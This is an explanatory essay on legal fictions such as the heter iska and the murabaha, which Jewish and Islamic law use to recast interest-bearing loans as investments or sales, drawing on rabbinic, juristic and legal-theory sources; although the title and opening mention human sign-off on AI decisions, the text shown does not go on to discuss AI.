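# Legal Fictions Around Religious Prohibitions, and Human Sign-Off on AI Decisions

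## The three prohibitions and what a legal fiction is

Jewish law and Islamic law both forbid lending at interest, and Jewish law also forbids many kinds of work on the Sabbath, the day of rest from Friday evening to Saturday night. Over the centuries, believers have devised contracts, and more recently machines, that follow the wording of these rules while providing much of what the rules seem to forbid, such as a return on money or a lamp that comes on during the Sabbath. Many of these devices rest on what lawyers call a legal fiction. People in both religions have long disagreed about whether such devices respect the rules or undermine them, and there is now a related dispute over laws that require a person to approve decisions proposed by an AI system.

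A bank can finance a customer's purchase in two ways. It can lend the customer 100 to buy goods and collect 105 a year later, or it can buy the goods itself for 100 and immediately resell them to the customer for 105, payable in a year. Either way, the bank puts up 100, and the customer has the goods today and owes 105 next year. Yet under Islamic law the loan contract is void and the resale is a legitimate trade. *Losing Interest*, Lubetsky's comparison of how several legal traditions treat such bargains, gives this example as two purchases of a $100,000 house at 5 percent.

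The differences are that the parties now call the extra 5 a trading profit and that the bank owns the goods for a time, perhaps only minutes. If the goods perish during that time, the bank bears the loss. A lender of money doesn't take this risk, because the borrower owes the 105 whatever happens to the goods. Even so, Lubetsky thinks that an accountant, a Western jurist or a rabbi would almost certainly class some or all of the markup as interest.

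People who defend these devices hold that in a religious rule the legal category is the substance, so they reject the description that only the form has changed. On their view God forbade one kind of transaction and permitted another, and two people who make a sale have done the permitted thing, whatever the payments look like. They can cite Qur'an 2:275, where people object that trade is just like riba, the forbidden gain, and are told that God has permitted trade and forbidden riba. The answer does not deny the likeness. Critics can reply that the verse assumes that trade and riba differ, so a sale in which nobody really trades belongs with riba. Anyone who argues from equal cash flows, or from the title of the contract, is therefore already assuming one side of this dispute.

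### The rules and the people they bind

Ribbit is the Hebrew term for interest on a loan between Jews. Exodus 22:24 forbids it on a loan to "My people, even to the poor with thee", and Leviticus 25:35–37 forbids taking interest or increase, on money or food, from a brother who has grown poor. Deuteronomy 23:20–21 forbids interest on anything lent to a brother, without mentioning poverty, and allows it on loans to a foreigner. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Usury*, the passages in Exodus and Leviticus seem to apply only to people in distress, while Deuteronomy covers all moneylending except business with foreigners. Interest at any rate breaks the rule, even a tenth of a percent.

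The prohibition on interest binds the borrower, the guarantor, the witnesses and the scribe who writes the deed, as well as the lender. This is unusual, since Jewish law rarely holds accessories responsible for an offence. No court flogs any of them, but the lender must give the interest back.

The rabbis of the Talmud, the compilation of legal debate on which later Jewish law builds, extended the rule well beyond money. A borrower may not let the lender live in his house rent-free. Lending a bushel of wheat for a bushel is suspect, because the price may rise before the borrower returns it. Even greeting the lender counts as interest if the borrower would not otherwise have done so. The rabbis called these cases the dust of interest. A borrower who has paid it cannot recover it in court, though he can recover interest fixed in advance.

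Wolf writes in *The Prohibition of Ribbit in the Modern World*, a lesson for the Israeli seminary Yeshivat Har Etzion, that biblical law forbids only a return that the parties fix at the time of the loan. If the lender may get back no more than he lent, the prohibition is merely rabbinic. On this view, a drafter can make the prohibition less serious by making the return even slightly uncertain.

The bank's resale at 105 at first appears to violate Jewish law. A buyer owes the price at the moment of sale, so the Talmud treats a higher price for later payment as interest. The rabbis then all but abolished this rule in practice by letting a seller charge the higher price as long as the parties did not expressly state the increase.

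Riba means "increase" or "growth" in Arabic. Lubetsky traces the ban to three passages of the Qur'an, which readers usually identify as 2:275–279, 3:130 and 4:161. Later scholars divided riba into interest on loans and the unequal exchange of commodities, and have argued for centuries about the scope of each. Leading modern rulings from Egypt and Pakistan count as riba any amount that the parties stipulate on top of a loan's principal, however small. Most Muslim jurists today agree, but some dissent, including the Dubai Court of Cassation in one decision. The ban applies to Muslims who pay riba as well as those who take it. In a saying from one of the most authoritative collections, Muhammad curses both of them, along with the clerk and the two witnesses. The Talmud lists nearly the same people.

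The Sabbath commandment in Exodus 20:8–11 forbids work by the householder, his children, his servants, his animals and the stranger within his gates. It does not mention tools, an omission that later mattered for machines. Exodus 35:3 adds a ban on kindling fire. The Mishnah, the law collection of about 200 CE at the core of the Talmud, sorts forbidden labour into thirty-nine classes, including sowing, baking, building, and lighting or putting out a fire. Work is forbidden because of its type rather than the effort it takes, so a Jew may carry a heavy table across the dining room on the Sabbath but may not strike a match.

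Rabbinic authorities applied these rules to electricity by analogy. Most classed switching on an old-fashioned bulb as kindling or a closely related labour, because its filament is metal that glows with heat. They disagreed about appliances that do not glow. Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz, a leading twentieth-century authority, held that closing a circuit counts as building. Others relied on a rabbinic ban on bringing something new into being. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach of Jerusalem doubted both arguments and based the prohibition largely on settled custom. Orthodox practice is therefore far more uniform than the reasons for it, and a machine that is permitted under one of these theories may not be permitted under another.

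### Fictions, frauds and loopholes

People who simply break a rule need no legal fiction. Jewish lenders at Elephantine, in Egypt, routinely charged interest in the fifth century BCE, and Jewish Virtual Library notes that they used no legal fictions to get round the ban. A community that can repeal its law can also do without legal fictions. The English Parliament banned lending at interest in 1487 and by 1545 had allowed rates of up to 10 percent. No rabbi or mufti can repeal Deuteronomy or the Qur'an, so believers who want credit but also want to obey the law have to work with the text as it stands.

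The English jurist Henry Sumner Maine, in *Ancient Law* (1861), listed fictions with equity and legislation as the three means by which law keeps up with society. *The Ethics of Legal Fictions* (Stern, 2017) quotes his definition of a fiction as any assumption that conceals, or pretends to conceal, a change in a rule of law, "its letter remaining unchanged, its operation being modified". In one of Maine's examples, the Court of Queen's Bench in London took over cases that belonged to a rival court by accepting the allegation that the defendant was already in the custody of the king's marshal. Maine thought that fictions had once been useful, because they let law improve without offending people's dislike of change. But he thought they had outlived their usefulness, since the old rule stays on the books and nobody can tell from reading it what the law now is.

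Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher writing in the early 1930s, emphasised what the speaker knows. He defined a fiction as either "a statement propounded with a complete or partial consciousness of its falsity" or a false statement that people recognise as useful. For instance, English litigants used to plead that Bordeaux is in London. The court accepted this because it let the court hear a dispute that the parties would otherwise have had to take to France.

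Maine writes about concealment and Fuller about knowledge, but their accounts are compatible. Every lawyer in the room knew where Bordeaux was, but the plea left unsaid that the court had extended its jurisdiction. For the religious devices, we can combine the two accounts and define a legal fiction as a description that the law accepts for its consequences, although the people who use it know that it does not fit the facts well.

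A fiction differs from a fraud because the people using it know it is false. A seller who hides a crack in a wall relies on the buyer believing that the wall is sound, whereas both parties to an interest-avoiding contract normally know why they signed it, as does the rabbi or jurist who approved the wording. Commenting on Fuller's definition, Stern says that fictions are neither lies nor mistakes. Knauer, in *Legal fictions and juristic truth*, reports Fuller's view that a fiction is dangerous only when somebody believes it, and becomes more dangerous the less openly people acknowledge its falsity. This defence of fictions therefore depends on their users understanding them. Wolf mentions authorities who allow the heter iska, the Jewish contract that recasts a loan as an investment, only to people who understand how it works, but he adds that actual practice is nothing like this.

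Fictions are related to two accepted devices in the law of evidence, conjectures and presumptions. *What's in a Name?* (Luft, 2024), a philosophical defence of legal fictions against the charge of fraud, uses a scheme from Leibniz to distinguish the three. A conjecture is a judgment that something is probably true, such as the gardener's guilt after a witness incriminates him. A presumption is a judgment that a court must treat as true until somebody disproves it, such as the innocence of the accused. A fiction holds regardless of the evidence, as in Luft's example of a rule that deems a child born outside marriage unrelated to its father. He finds this immunity to evidence clearest in presumptions that the law allows nobody to rebut. It seems to follow that a drafter can turn a presumption into something close to a fiction without changing its wording, by allowing contrary proof but making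 it nearly impossible to bring.

A loophole is a case that a rule's wording leaves out, though its purpose seems to cover it. Using one doesn't require describing anything falsely. The Talmud discusses a Jew who lends money at interest to a non-Jew, who then lends it to the Jew who originally wanted it. The ban on interest covers only loans between Jews, so both loans are valid, and the parties describe each one accurately.

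Some defenders say their devices are not evasions either, a position Wolf reports among later authorities on the heter iska. Fuller considered a similar argument about the common-law maxim that husband and wife are one. The argument was that if a court can create rights and treats the couple as one, they are legally one. Fuller answered that courts did not in fact treat them as one, so the maxim misdescribed even their legal position. Applying the same test to a religious contract means checking whether the law treats the money as an investment throughout, including when the business fails, or only when the lender collects.

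Wolf also sketches a bolder defence, which concedes that the heter iska is an evasion. On this argument, every detail of the Torah's prohibitions binds for all time, but taking interest is not morally wrong in a modern economy, so there is no harm in solving a legal problem by legal means. Wolf himself warns against treating such allowances as blanket permission, and he appeals to the Torah's intentions. Part of the difficulty is that the classification of ribbit is unsettled. The *Shulchan Arukh*, the standard sixteenth-century code, places it under ritual law, while the Mishnah places it under civil law. If ribbit resembles a dietary law, putting the transaction in the right category may be all that obedience requires, but if the rule exists to protect borrowers, it matters what the borrower ends up paying.

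### The parts of a device

Four parts are enough to describe any of these devices. The forbidden result is what the parties would have obtained directly. The permitted category is the kind of transaction or event they move it into, and the formal act is the step that moves it there. The escape clause is the term or event that would make the device end differently from the forbidden transaction. The table applies these four parts to the bank's resale and to two contracts from the Talmud that Jewish Virtual Library describes.

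| Device | Forbidden result | Permitted category | Formal act | Escape clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resale on credit | 105 next year for 100 today | Profit on a sale | The bank buys the goods, then resells them | The goods perish while the bank owns them |
| Farmer's conveyance | A return on a loan to a farmer | Income from one's own land | The farmer conveys his land to the lender and stays on as tenant | The harvest fails and there is no produce to collect |
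| Sale and buyback | 100 later for 90 today | Two separate sales | The lender sells goods on credit for 100 and at once buys them back for 90 in cash | Hardly any, since the goods return to the lender immediately |

The escape clauses differ in how much risk they leave the lender. A failed harvest is an ordinary event, so a lender who accepts the crop as repayment shares the farmer's risk. In the sale and buyback, almost nothing can turn out differently. The rabbis accepted that some devices of this sort were legally valid but still forbade them as reprehensible because they involved a stratagem, or ha'arama. Muslim jurists call a legal stratagem, good or bad, a hila. *Early Juristic Approaches to the Application of Ḥiyal (Legal Devices)* (Sadique, 2008) recounts a precedent that defenders of hila cite, in which Muhammad disapproved of exchanging unequal quantities of dates and told people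 to sell one kind for silver and buy the other.

A sham is an arrangement whose stated terms could never operate, so jurists or courts treat it as the thing it disguises. Whether a device is a sham therefore depends heavily on whether its escape clause can be used in practice. In the traditional deed for a heter iska, the lender agrees to share any loss, but the borrower must prove the loss with particular evidence, which Jewish Virtual Library calls "mostly unobtainable". If a borrower whose business has really failed can sometimes produce that evidence, the lender has taken on a small risk. If no borrower ever could, the promise to share losses has no effect, and it is hard to say how the investment differs from a loan.

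## The heter iska: how a loan is written as an investment

The heter iska depends on the distinction in Jewish law between lending money and entrusting it to someone. A borrower owns the money he receives and may spend it on himself, but he owes the lender an equal sum on the due date. In a bailment, or pikadon, the owner still owns what he hands over, so the holder must look after it and may not use it up for his own benefit.

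Rosensweig (2026), in *Debt, Equity, and the Tricky Case of the Iska*, an article for the rabbinical court Beth Din of America, warns that money is not always lent and objects are not always entrusted. A neighbour who borrows a dozen eggs has taken a loan, because he may eat them and owes a dozen eggs later. A purse full of cash left with a cloakroom attendant is entrusted for safekeeping, which makes it a bailment. Money in a bank account is a loan to the bank, although most customers think of it as safekeeping.

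Rabbinic authorities distinguish loans from bailments by who bears the loss if the money is lost through nobody's fault. Someone who borrows to buy a house owes the full debt even if a tornado destroys the house. But if lightning burns a bicycle that a traveller left in a neighbour's garage, the traveller bears the loss. The test makes sense because an owner normally bears the loss of his property. If one party can demand the whole sum whatever happened to the money, he no longer owned the money and had only a claim against the other party.

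Ribbit can arise only on a loan. An owner whose property gains value, or who charges rent for it, is not taking interest. This applies to coins as well as tools. The Tosefta, an early companion to the Mishnah, allows an owner to rent coins to a money changer to display or to train an apprentice with, as long as the owner bears the loss if someone takes them by force.

An iska, literally a business venture, extends this reasoning to money that the holder will spend. The investor authorises a manager to exchange the money for other assets and owns whatever the manager buys. If the manager spends 1,000,000 on a rental house, the investor owns the house, so he gains if its price rises and loses if it falls.

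### Half loan, half bailment

In Talmudic times, investors often gave a trader money or goods in return for half the profit, without saying who owned what or who would bear a loss. The sages of Nehardea, a Babylonian town, set a default rule that half of the investment is a loan to the trader and half is a bailment, which the investor still owns. The parties may agree on other proportions or make the whole investment a bailment.

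Rosensweig illustrates the default rule with an investment of 1,000,000. The manager owns 500,000 as a borrower and holds the other 500,000 for the investor. If the venture grows to 1,300,000, each half is worth 650,000. The investor takes his half and collects the 500,000 loan, so he ends with 1,150,000 and the manager with 150,000. If the venture shrinks to 800,000, each half is worth 400,000. The investor takes his half and collects the 500,000 loan, so he ends with 900,000. The manager has to pay 100,000 of that with his own money, so each of them loses 100,000.

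The table compares this result with those of a bailment of the whole sum and a forbidden loan at 15 percent, a rate chosen to match the iska's result in the good year.

| Arrangement | Venture grows to 1,300,000 | Venture shrinks to 800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All bailment, before the manager's wage | Investor 1,300,000; manager 0 | Investor 800,000; manager 0 |
| Half loan, half bailment | Investor 1,150,000; manager 150,000 | Investor 900,000; manager loses 100,000 |
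| Loan at 15 percent | Lender 1,150,000; borrower 150,000 | Lender 1,150,000; borrower loses 350,000 |

The iska and the loan produce the same payments in the good year, but in the bad year the investor is 250,000 worse off than the lender. Most of the clauses that later drafters added to the iska were meant to close that gap.

Under the half-and-half rule, the manager works on the investor's half as well as his own. If he does so for nothing because he wanted the loan, his labour is a kind of interest, so the Mishnah requires the investor to pay him a wage. Hadran's *Heter Iska*, a collection of translated sources, includes a Talmudic story about a deed in which Rav Ilish, a respected scholar, and his partner split both profit and loss equally. The sage Rava refused to believe it, reasoning that so great a man would not lead others into sin. He concluded that the manager must really have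 been paid through better terms, either half the profit and a third of the loss, or two-thirds of the profit and half the loss.

Later law required much less. According to the notes in the Beth Din of America's *Shtar Iska Agreement*, a standard contract, one small coin is enough if the parties agree on it at the outset. The contract sets the payment at $1.00.

### Protecting the principal

Many investors didn't want to share losses. They could not make the manager guarantee the money, because the rabbis forbade any investment in which the investor was likely to gain and unlikely to lose. In the Middle Ages, drafters began to look for indirect ways to protect investors from losses.

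R. Baruch b. Isaac, a French Talmudist of about 1200, used the law of agents to protect the investor from loss. If a man gives his agent money to buy wheat and the agent buys barley, the agent bears any loss but cannot keep the whole profit. R. Baruch advised the investor to accept the full risk of loss and then give very narrow instructions, such as to lend the money only against pledges of gold and silver. A manager who obeyed would be unlikely to lose anything, but one who wanted a better return would almost certainly disobey and so bear any loss himself. The Beth Din of America's notes give a more extreme version, in which the investor tells the manager to bury the money.

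Shneur Zalman of Liadi, the founder of Chabad Hasidism, denies that the arrangement counts as ha'arama, although it looks like a ruse because both parties expect the breach. In his law code, available in English as *The Laws Governing the Prohibition Against Taking Interest*, he acknowledges that the investor wants the manager to disobey. A medieval ruling that Rosensweig cites gives a reason for not treating it as a ruse. The manager could always have followed his instructions, which would have left the investor open to both gain and loss. R. Baruch added that the manager does no wrong by departing from the terms, since he is trying to earn more for both sides.

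His device protected the principal but did nothing to guarantee a return. If the venture earned nothing, the investor got only his money back.

In the fifteenth century someone asked R. Israel Isserlin, a leading Austrian rabbi, about a case involving two men, Reuven and Shimon. Reuven wanted to give Shimon money to lend at interest, which Rosensweig takes to mean lending to non-Jews. Reuven wanted a fixed payment from Shimon and almost complete security for his principal. If Reuven lent Shimon the money, the fixed payment would be ribbit.

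Isserlin, in number 302 of his collection *Terumat ha-Deshen*, starts by giving Reuven more risk. The Talmud seems to disapprove of Rav Chama, who rented out coins by the day. Isserlin explained that Rav Chama had accepted the risk of unavoidable accidents but had left theft and loss to the renter. So Reuven should accept the risk of unavoidable accidents, theft and loss, and even of Shimon's ordinary negligence. Shimon would be liable only for negligence so gross that it amounted to destroying the money with his own hands. With nearly all the risk on Reuven, the money is plainly Reuven's bailment, and Shimon's fixed payment is rent.

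Isserlin then removed most of this risk through the rules of proof. The Talmud allows parties to a loan to agree that only two named people can testify to its repayment. Similarly, Reuven and Shimon would agree to presume that any loss came from gross negligence unless the town's rabbi and cantor testified otherwise from full knowledge. Isserlin described these two as the sort of men who know something of the town's trade, but thought it almost certain that they would not know what had happened to this money. Shimon will therefore nearly always have to repay Reuven, even though the contract puts almost every risk on Reuven.

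Before giving his solution, Isserlin wrote that he feared such fine distinctions, and the search for devices to permit dealings in interest, might make the words of the Torah "a mockery and a jest". He went ahead, citing a verse from Hosea that says the righteous walk in God's ways. The verse continues that sinners stumble in them, and Rosensweig thinks Isserlin cited it to show that his answer was meant for people wise enough to follow its subtleties. R. Mordechai Yafeh, a sixteenth-century authority known as the Levush after his code, gave the more practical explanation that Isserlin wanted to provide a living for people who had money but no skill in trade. Neither explanation removes Isserlin's fear, because anyone can sign a printed heter iska.

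Later authorities simplified the scheme by dropping the presumption of gross negligence and requiring the manager to prove that there had been a loss at all. This changed his legal duty from paying compensation for ruining the investor's money, as in Isserlin's version, to returning a deposit that the court presumes he still has.

They also disagreed about the witnesses. The Taz, a seventeenth-century commentary on the *Shulchan Arukh*, accepts the rabbi and the cantor only if they know something of the manager's business, and says it is certainly forbidden to make proof impossible by choosing people who know nothing about it. Others accepted any two valid witnesses. This is easier for the manager, but still leaves him far worse off than ordinary law, under which the investor would have to disprove a claim of loss and the judges could consider account books, probabilities and the word of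 people who don't qualify as formal witnesses.

It remained unclear what the two witnesses must have seen. One authority whom Rosensweig cites asked whether they had to stay with the manager day and night. *Chelkat Binyamin*, a modern work on ribbit, answers that they may examine the business's records, because an investor who insisted on constant observation would bear too little risk of loss and the contract would be forbidden. The outcome of Spiro v. Fink later depended on this question.

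### Fixing the return

Sefaria's *Promissory Loans*, a chapter by the American rabbi J. David Bleich, traces the first heter iska document to R. Mendel Avigdors of sixteenth-century Cracow. Avigdors based it on a rule in the *Shulchan Arukh* under which the money is first a bailment and then a loan. The investor advances 100 coins, and the manager trades with them for the investor, at the investor's risk, until there are 200. The 200 coins then become an ordinary interest-free loan, and the manager keeps all further profit.

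The Vilna Gaon, an eighteenth-century scholar, was astonished that the code allowed this. The manager works for the investor only because he wants the loan that follows, and the Gaon doubted that paying him a wage removed the problem. The arrangement also had a commercial defect for the lender, whose gain did not depend on how long the manager kept the money. According to Bleich, drafters solved this by returning to the half-loan, half-bailment form, in which the investor could agree to take no more than a stated part of the profit.

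The manager could still say that he had earned nothing. Yafeh reports that one teacher tried to prevent this by extending Isserlin's clause. The parties would set a date by which the 100 coins were to become 200, and would presume that the profit had been made unless the rabbi and the cantor testified that it had not. Yafeh thought this was outright interest. The principal, he argued, is a known sum that the manager has received, so the investor can honestly say that it is in the manager's hands until somebody proves a loss. But nobody knows at the start what a business will earn, so in Yafeh's view an investor who claims a certain profit in advance is posing as a prophet, and is a false prophet if the profit never comes.

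Yafeh also said that business losses usually come to light, but people rarely know what somebody else has earned, so a requirement of witnesses to the absence of profit could never be met. The parties, he mocked, might as well name one witness at the eastern end of the world and one at the western end. He argued that if such an easy solution existed, the Torah would not have forbidden interest. He had heard from lenders who took their "profit" even when they believed the borrower had made none, because they thought the wording of the deed permitted it. In his view, an investor had to accept some risk and believe the manager about whether there was a profit.

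The clause that came into general use relies on an oath. The manager may report any profit, or none, but he must solemnly swear to it. If he prefers not to swear, he pays a fixed sum and the investor asks no more questions. Pious Jews avoid oaths even when telling the truth. The *Shulchan Arukh* warns that King Yannai lost a thousand towns because their people swore oaths, even though they kept them. Most managers could therefore be expected to pay the fixed sum.

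Authorities explain the payment in three ways. Some regard it as the presumed profit, which the manager can rebut by oath. Others treat it as the price at which he buys out the investor's share, or as a settlement that releases him from swearing. All three explanations require that he really could have sworn. The Beth Din of America's notes say that if he had no choice but to pay the fixed sum, the payment would certainly be interest.

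The payment also has to be plausible as a share of profit. The investor owns half of the venture, so he is entitled to half of what it earns. A payment of 7 percent on an advance of $100,000 comes to $7,000, so the parties must be assuming a profit of $14,000, or 14 percent. Rabbi Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority of the twentieth century, gave the example of a business expected to earn 18 percent, for which the payment should not exceed 9 percent. A fixed payment of 15 percent would need a business with a realistic prospect of earning 30 percent. If the parties write in the market rate of interest without asking what the business might earn, they lose one of the few features that tie the payment to a real venture.

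Several authorities, including Feinstein, hold that the investor can't demand an oath about something he already knows to be true, since it would be an oath in vain. If he can't demand the oath, he can't take money in place of it either. Bleich notes one authority who disagrees.

### Protection against permissibility

Isserlin's witnesses and the oath about profits are both obstacles to proof, and every such obstacle makes the investor's money safer and his position more like a lender's. If drafters remove the obstacles, the contract is clearly an investment but no longer gives the investor what he wanted. Rosensweig describes this as a conflict between the civil-law aim of getting the money back and the ritual prohibition on interest, in which a gain for one is a loss for the other.

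Authorities generally decide this by asking whether the manager has a way out, even if he will probably never use it. *Brit Yehudah*, a modern code of these laws, allows the strict witness clause because the manager might still prove a loss, however remote the chance. It says the same of the oath. This standard is very easy to meet. In the shrinking venture above, the investor's share of the loss was 100,000. If managers could prove one such loss in ten, the investor would bear 10,000 on average; at one in a thousand, he would bear 100. None of these rulings sets a minimum probability, so even the smaller risk would apparently be enough.

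The investor's risk differs in law from an ordinary lender's, even if the lender's is arguably greater because borrowers go bankrupt. A bankrupt borrower still owes the debt, even if he can't pay it, whereas a manager who proves a loss owes nothing for the investor's part of it. This legal difference exists even if the proof almost never succeeds.

The chance of proving a loss can shrink toward zero without anyone intending it. In *Heter Iska*, a correspondent of the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham describes agreements in which the manager must supply his proof every month and loses the right to do so if he misses a month. The correspondent asks whether such a remote possibility is still enough. Electronic trading has made eyewitness proof of a loss even harder.

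Rabbinical courts today almost never administer oaths, and the Beth Din of America's rules do not require its judges to. Rosensweig thinks the oath is a problem for the contract whether or not a court allows it. Many people who now sign a heter iska for a commercial loan would gladly swear that they made no profit, so a court that let them swear would leave the investor without his return. A court that refuses to hear any oath leaves the manager with no way to avoid the payment, which then looks like interest.

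Rabbi Shiloh Raphael, whose study Bleich discusses, proposed a replacement that needs no oath. The investor would have the right to inspect the manager's accounts and to join in decisions about spending the money, and the manager could pay a fixed sum to end both rights and keep the investor out of his business. The manager could also use the accounts as evidence that there was no profit.

### Banks, forms and consumer loans

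All banks in Israel now sign a heter iska, according to the Steinsaltz Center's *Interest*. Under this agreement, when a customer borrows, the bank is the investor and the customer manages the money. When a customer makes a deposit, the customer is the investor, and the money the bank adds to the account is a share of its profits.

A bank can do this with one general document. Bank Leumi's chief executive signed one on 20 February 2023 on behalf of the bank and its subsidiaries. It subjects all their agreements, private and business, to the terms of a heter iska, including loans, deposits, guarantees, mortgages and savings (Bank Leumi, 2023).

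Private lenders have short forms. The Beth Din of America's version fits on one page and avoids the words "loan", "lender" and "borrower". The recipient acknowledges that he has received money for business, that he and the funder will share profits and losses equally, and that he "may pay" an annual percentage instead. The words "may pay" make this payment optional, whereas a loan would require it. Shneur Zalman had warned against writing an obligation to pay a stated amount per week, month or even year. In Bleich's even shorter method, the parties can take a standard loan form, replace the word "interest" with "dividend" or "return", and add a clause that incorporates his published heter iska by reference.

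Some drafters recommend making the whole sum a bailment, as in Isserlin's answer, and the parties in Spiro v. Fink did so. The Beth Din of America's notes cite *Brit Yehudah* against this, on the ground that people seldom entrust large sums to others this way, so the contract would be a "noticeable subterfuge".

The most serious objection to present practice concerns loans for personal use. Isserlin's Shimon was going to lend the money out at interest, so there was real income to share. A person who borrows to buy food or pay off a debt has no venture, so it is hard to see what profit his payments could represent. According to Shneur Zalman, if the manager spends more than the loan half on his upkeep, his lodging or an old debt, the money he spends becomes a loan to him, and any "profit" he later gives the investor is interest under biblical law. This holds even if he immediately replaces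 the money from other funds and trades successfully with those. He can avoid this result, for example, by transferring to the investor goods he already owns that are worth as much as the bailment half.

Feinstein also limits the heter iska to borrowers engaged in business, and wants both parties to know what the business is. He writes that the document "is not an incantation or charm". Around 1900 Rabbi Shalom Mordecai Schwadron had taken the opposite view. He conceded that a borrower who had earned no profit owed none. But the borrower had been free to invest the money, the investor could demand that he swear he had not, and the borrower could pay to avoid swearing. On Schwadron's reasoning, the payment depends on the borrower's reluctance to swear even a true oath, not on any profit.

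Rabbi Joseph Saul Nathanson, writing in the nineteenth century, tried instead to find a profit. He reasoned that a teacher in debt might have to leave teaching for better-paid work, so a loan that lets him stay is an investment in his income. He applied similar reasoning to a loan that saves a family from the forced sale of its home, because it spares them a loss on the house and the cost of rent. Bleich thinks this reasoning obviously extends to student loans. Rabbi Meir Arak replied that an iska can share only the profits of capital or of goods bought with it, and Bleich reports that most authorities agree with Arak. However, the Beth Din of America's notes cite the same responsum by Arak in support of the lenient view, so it is uncertain which authorities are on each side.

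Another argument for leniency in those notes is that money is fungible, so a borrower who spends the advance on groceries may have other money free to invest. Rabbi Moshe Sternbuch adds that so many ordinary people now buy shares that the investor can never be sure the borrower made no profit, and may therefore ask for an oath. These arguments are strongest when the investor knows little about the borrower's affairs, and weaker when a lender pays the seller of a house directly and can see that none of the money went into shares.

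According to the Steinsaltz Center, people generally rely on authorities who allow a heter iska for any loan, though others reject it for everyday purposes such as an overdraft. Abraham agrees with the critics about consumer borrowing, where he calls the heter iska a problematic legal fiction, and cites Rabbi Yaakov Ariel for the rule that only business borrowers should use it. He suspects that authorities tolerate the wider use because they no longer see why a bank should not profit from its money. Whether this has left the prohibition meaningless is a separate dispute. Some authorities would exempt limited companies from the prohibition altogether, but almost none will rely on this exemption without a heter iska as well.

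Feinstein suggested another way to structure mortgages, in a responsum that Hadran translates. If a house costs 20,000 and the buyer needs 10,000, the funder buys half the house. The buyer then rents that half for 850 a year, which is 8.5 percent of the sum advanced, and the funder must later sell it to him at the agreed price, even if the house has risen in value. Nobody has lent anything, so no interest can arise. Bleich points out that if the buyer defaults, a funder who co-owns the house would have to share the proceeds with him instead of taking what the buyer owes. Bleich therefore proposes that the funder own the whole house and rent it to the buyer, who pays as much each month as he would on a mortgage and receives the title at the end.

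## Murabaha and tawarruq: how a loan is written as a sale

The mortgage plans of Feinstein and Bleich avoid a loan by making the funder an owner of the house. Islamic banks also use ownership to avoid a loan. In what jurists call a murabaha, the bank buys an asset and resells it to the customer on credit, at cost plus a stated markup. El-Gamal (2005), in *Limits and Dangers of Shari‘a Arbitrage*, ranks the murabaha among the oldest and most common forms of Islamic finance. He credits a 1976 book by Sami Humud with one of the earliest proposals to use it in place of bank loans.

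The Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions (AAOIFI) sets standards for the industry. It issued its murabaha rules, Shari'ah Standard No. 8, in May 2002, and IslamicMarkets' *Murabahah* reproduces them. Some regulators have made the standard part of their own rules. The State Bank of Pakistan (2025) lists it among the AAOIFI standards it has adopted.

### Buying a car through murabaha

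Suppose a customer wants a car that costs 20,000 and will be able to pay in a year. He asks the bank to buy it, and may name a preferred dealer. On the same form, he can promise to buy the car from the bank afterwards. His promise can be binding, but he and the bank may not both make binding promises unless at least one of them can cancel, because that would be close to the bank selling a car it does not yet own.

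The bank then buys the car from the dealer for 20,000 and takes possession. It must have control of the car but does not need to move it. For goods bought abroad, a bill of lading is enough. Once the bank has possession, it bears the loss if the car is damaged or destroyed.

Finally, the bank sells the car to the customer for 21,000, payable in a year or in instalments. The contract must state both the price and the profit of 1,000. The parties may use an interest-rate index such as LIBOR, the rate at which London banks lent to one another, as a guide when they set the markup, but after they sign, neither the price nor the profit can change, even if LIBOR does.

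If the customer changes his mind before the sale, the bank can't force him to take the car. It can only claim the actual loss his broken promise caused. If the bank has to sell the car to someone else for 18,500, the customer owes the bank the 1,500 it lost, but not the 1,000 profit it had hoped to earn.

The table compares this purchase with a one-year loan of 20,000 at 5 percent, which the borrower spends on the same car. The loan figures assume that interest keeps accruing at the same rate until the borrower pays, and that the lender charges no other fees.

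| Event | Murabaha | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| The car burns while the bank owns it | The customer owes nothing, and the bank loses 20,000 less any insurance | The bank never owns the car, so a fire on the same day leaves the borrower owing 21,000 in a year |
| The car burns after the customer has bought it | The customer owes 21,000 | The borrower owes 21,000 |
| The customer pays six months late | 21,000 | 21,525 |
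| The customer pays six months early | 21,000, unless the bank chooses to accept less | 20,500 |

A bank that sells by murabaha may not charge for late payment, even if it agrees to give the customer more time. In December 1985, the jurists' academy of the Organization of the Islamic Conference (OIC), an association of Muslim states, prohibited any increase on an overdue debt, according to the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution on the Problem of Arrears in Islamic Financial Institutions*. If the customer pays six months late, the bank earns the same profit of 1,000 over eighteen months instead of twelve, or 3.3 percent a year.

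Standard 8 gives the bank other ways to make customers pay on time. It can take security, and it can demand the remaining instalments at once if the customer misses one without good reason. It can also have him promise in the contract to donate a sum to charity if he pays late. This may cost him as much as an ordinary borrower would pay for the delay, but the bank's sharia board, the jurists who supervise its products, must make sure that the bank keeps none of the money.

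The fixed price is a disadvantage to a customer who pays early. The bank may give up part of the price, but the contract can't promise him a rebate. If the bank refuses, a customer who pays off a one-year contract after six months still pays the full year's markup.

### How much risk the bank keeps

AAOIFI explains that the bank must take possession of what it sells so that it assumes the risk. But Standard 8 allows the bank to pass on or avoid most of the risks an ordinary car dealer takes. The customer's promise to buy protects the bank if the car's price falls. If the customer recommended the dealer, the bank can make the customer guarantee that the dealer will perform. The bank can also buy the car with a right to return it, and resell it "as is" without liability for defects.

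The bank must bear the risk that the car is destroyed before the customer takes possession. It may insure against this risk, and it must pay the premium itself, but it can include the premium in the cost it uses to calculate the customer's price. If the insurer pays out, the bank keeps all the money, even if it exceeds what the bank paid for the car. The bank's remaining risk is therefore a loss that the insurance doesn't cover.

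The size of this risk depends on how long the bank owns the car. Suppose one car in 500 is destroyed each year. Without insurance, a bank that owns a 20,000 car for thirty days has an expected loss of about 3.30. If it owns the car for one day, the expected loss is 0.11, compared with a markup of 1,000. Same-day resale removes nearly all of the expected loss but doesn't change the legal rule about who bears a loss.

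Agency clauses make it easy to keep the bank's ownership short. The bank appoints the customer as its agent to buy the car from the dealer. The customer takes delivery for the bank, notifies it, and offers to buy the car for himself. When the bank accepts the offer, the risk passes to him. The bank may never see the car and may own it only for as long as it takes to exchange messages.

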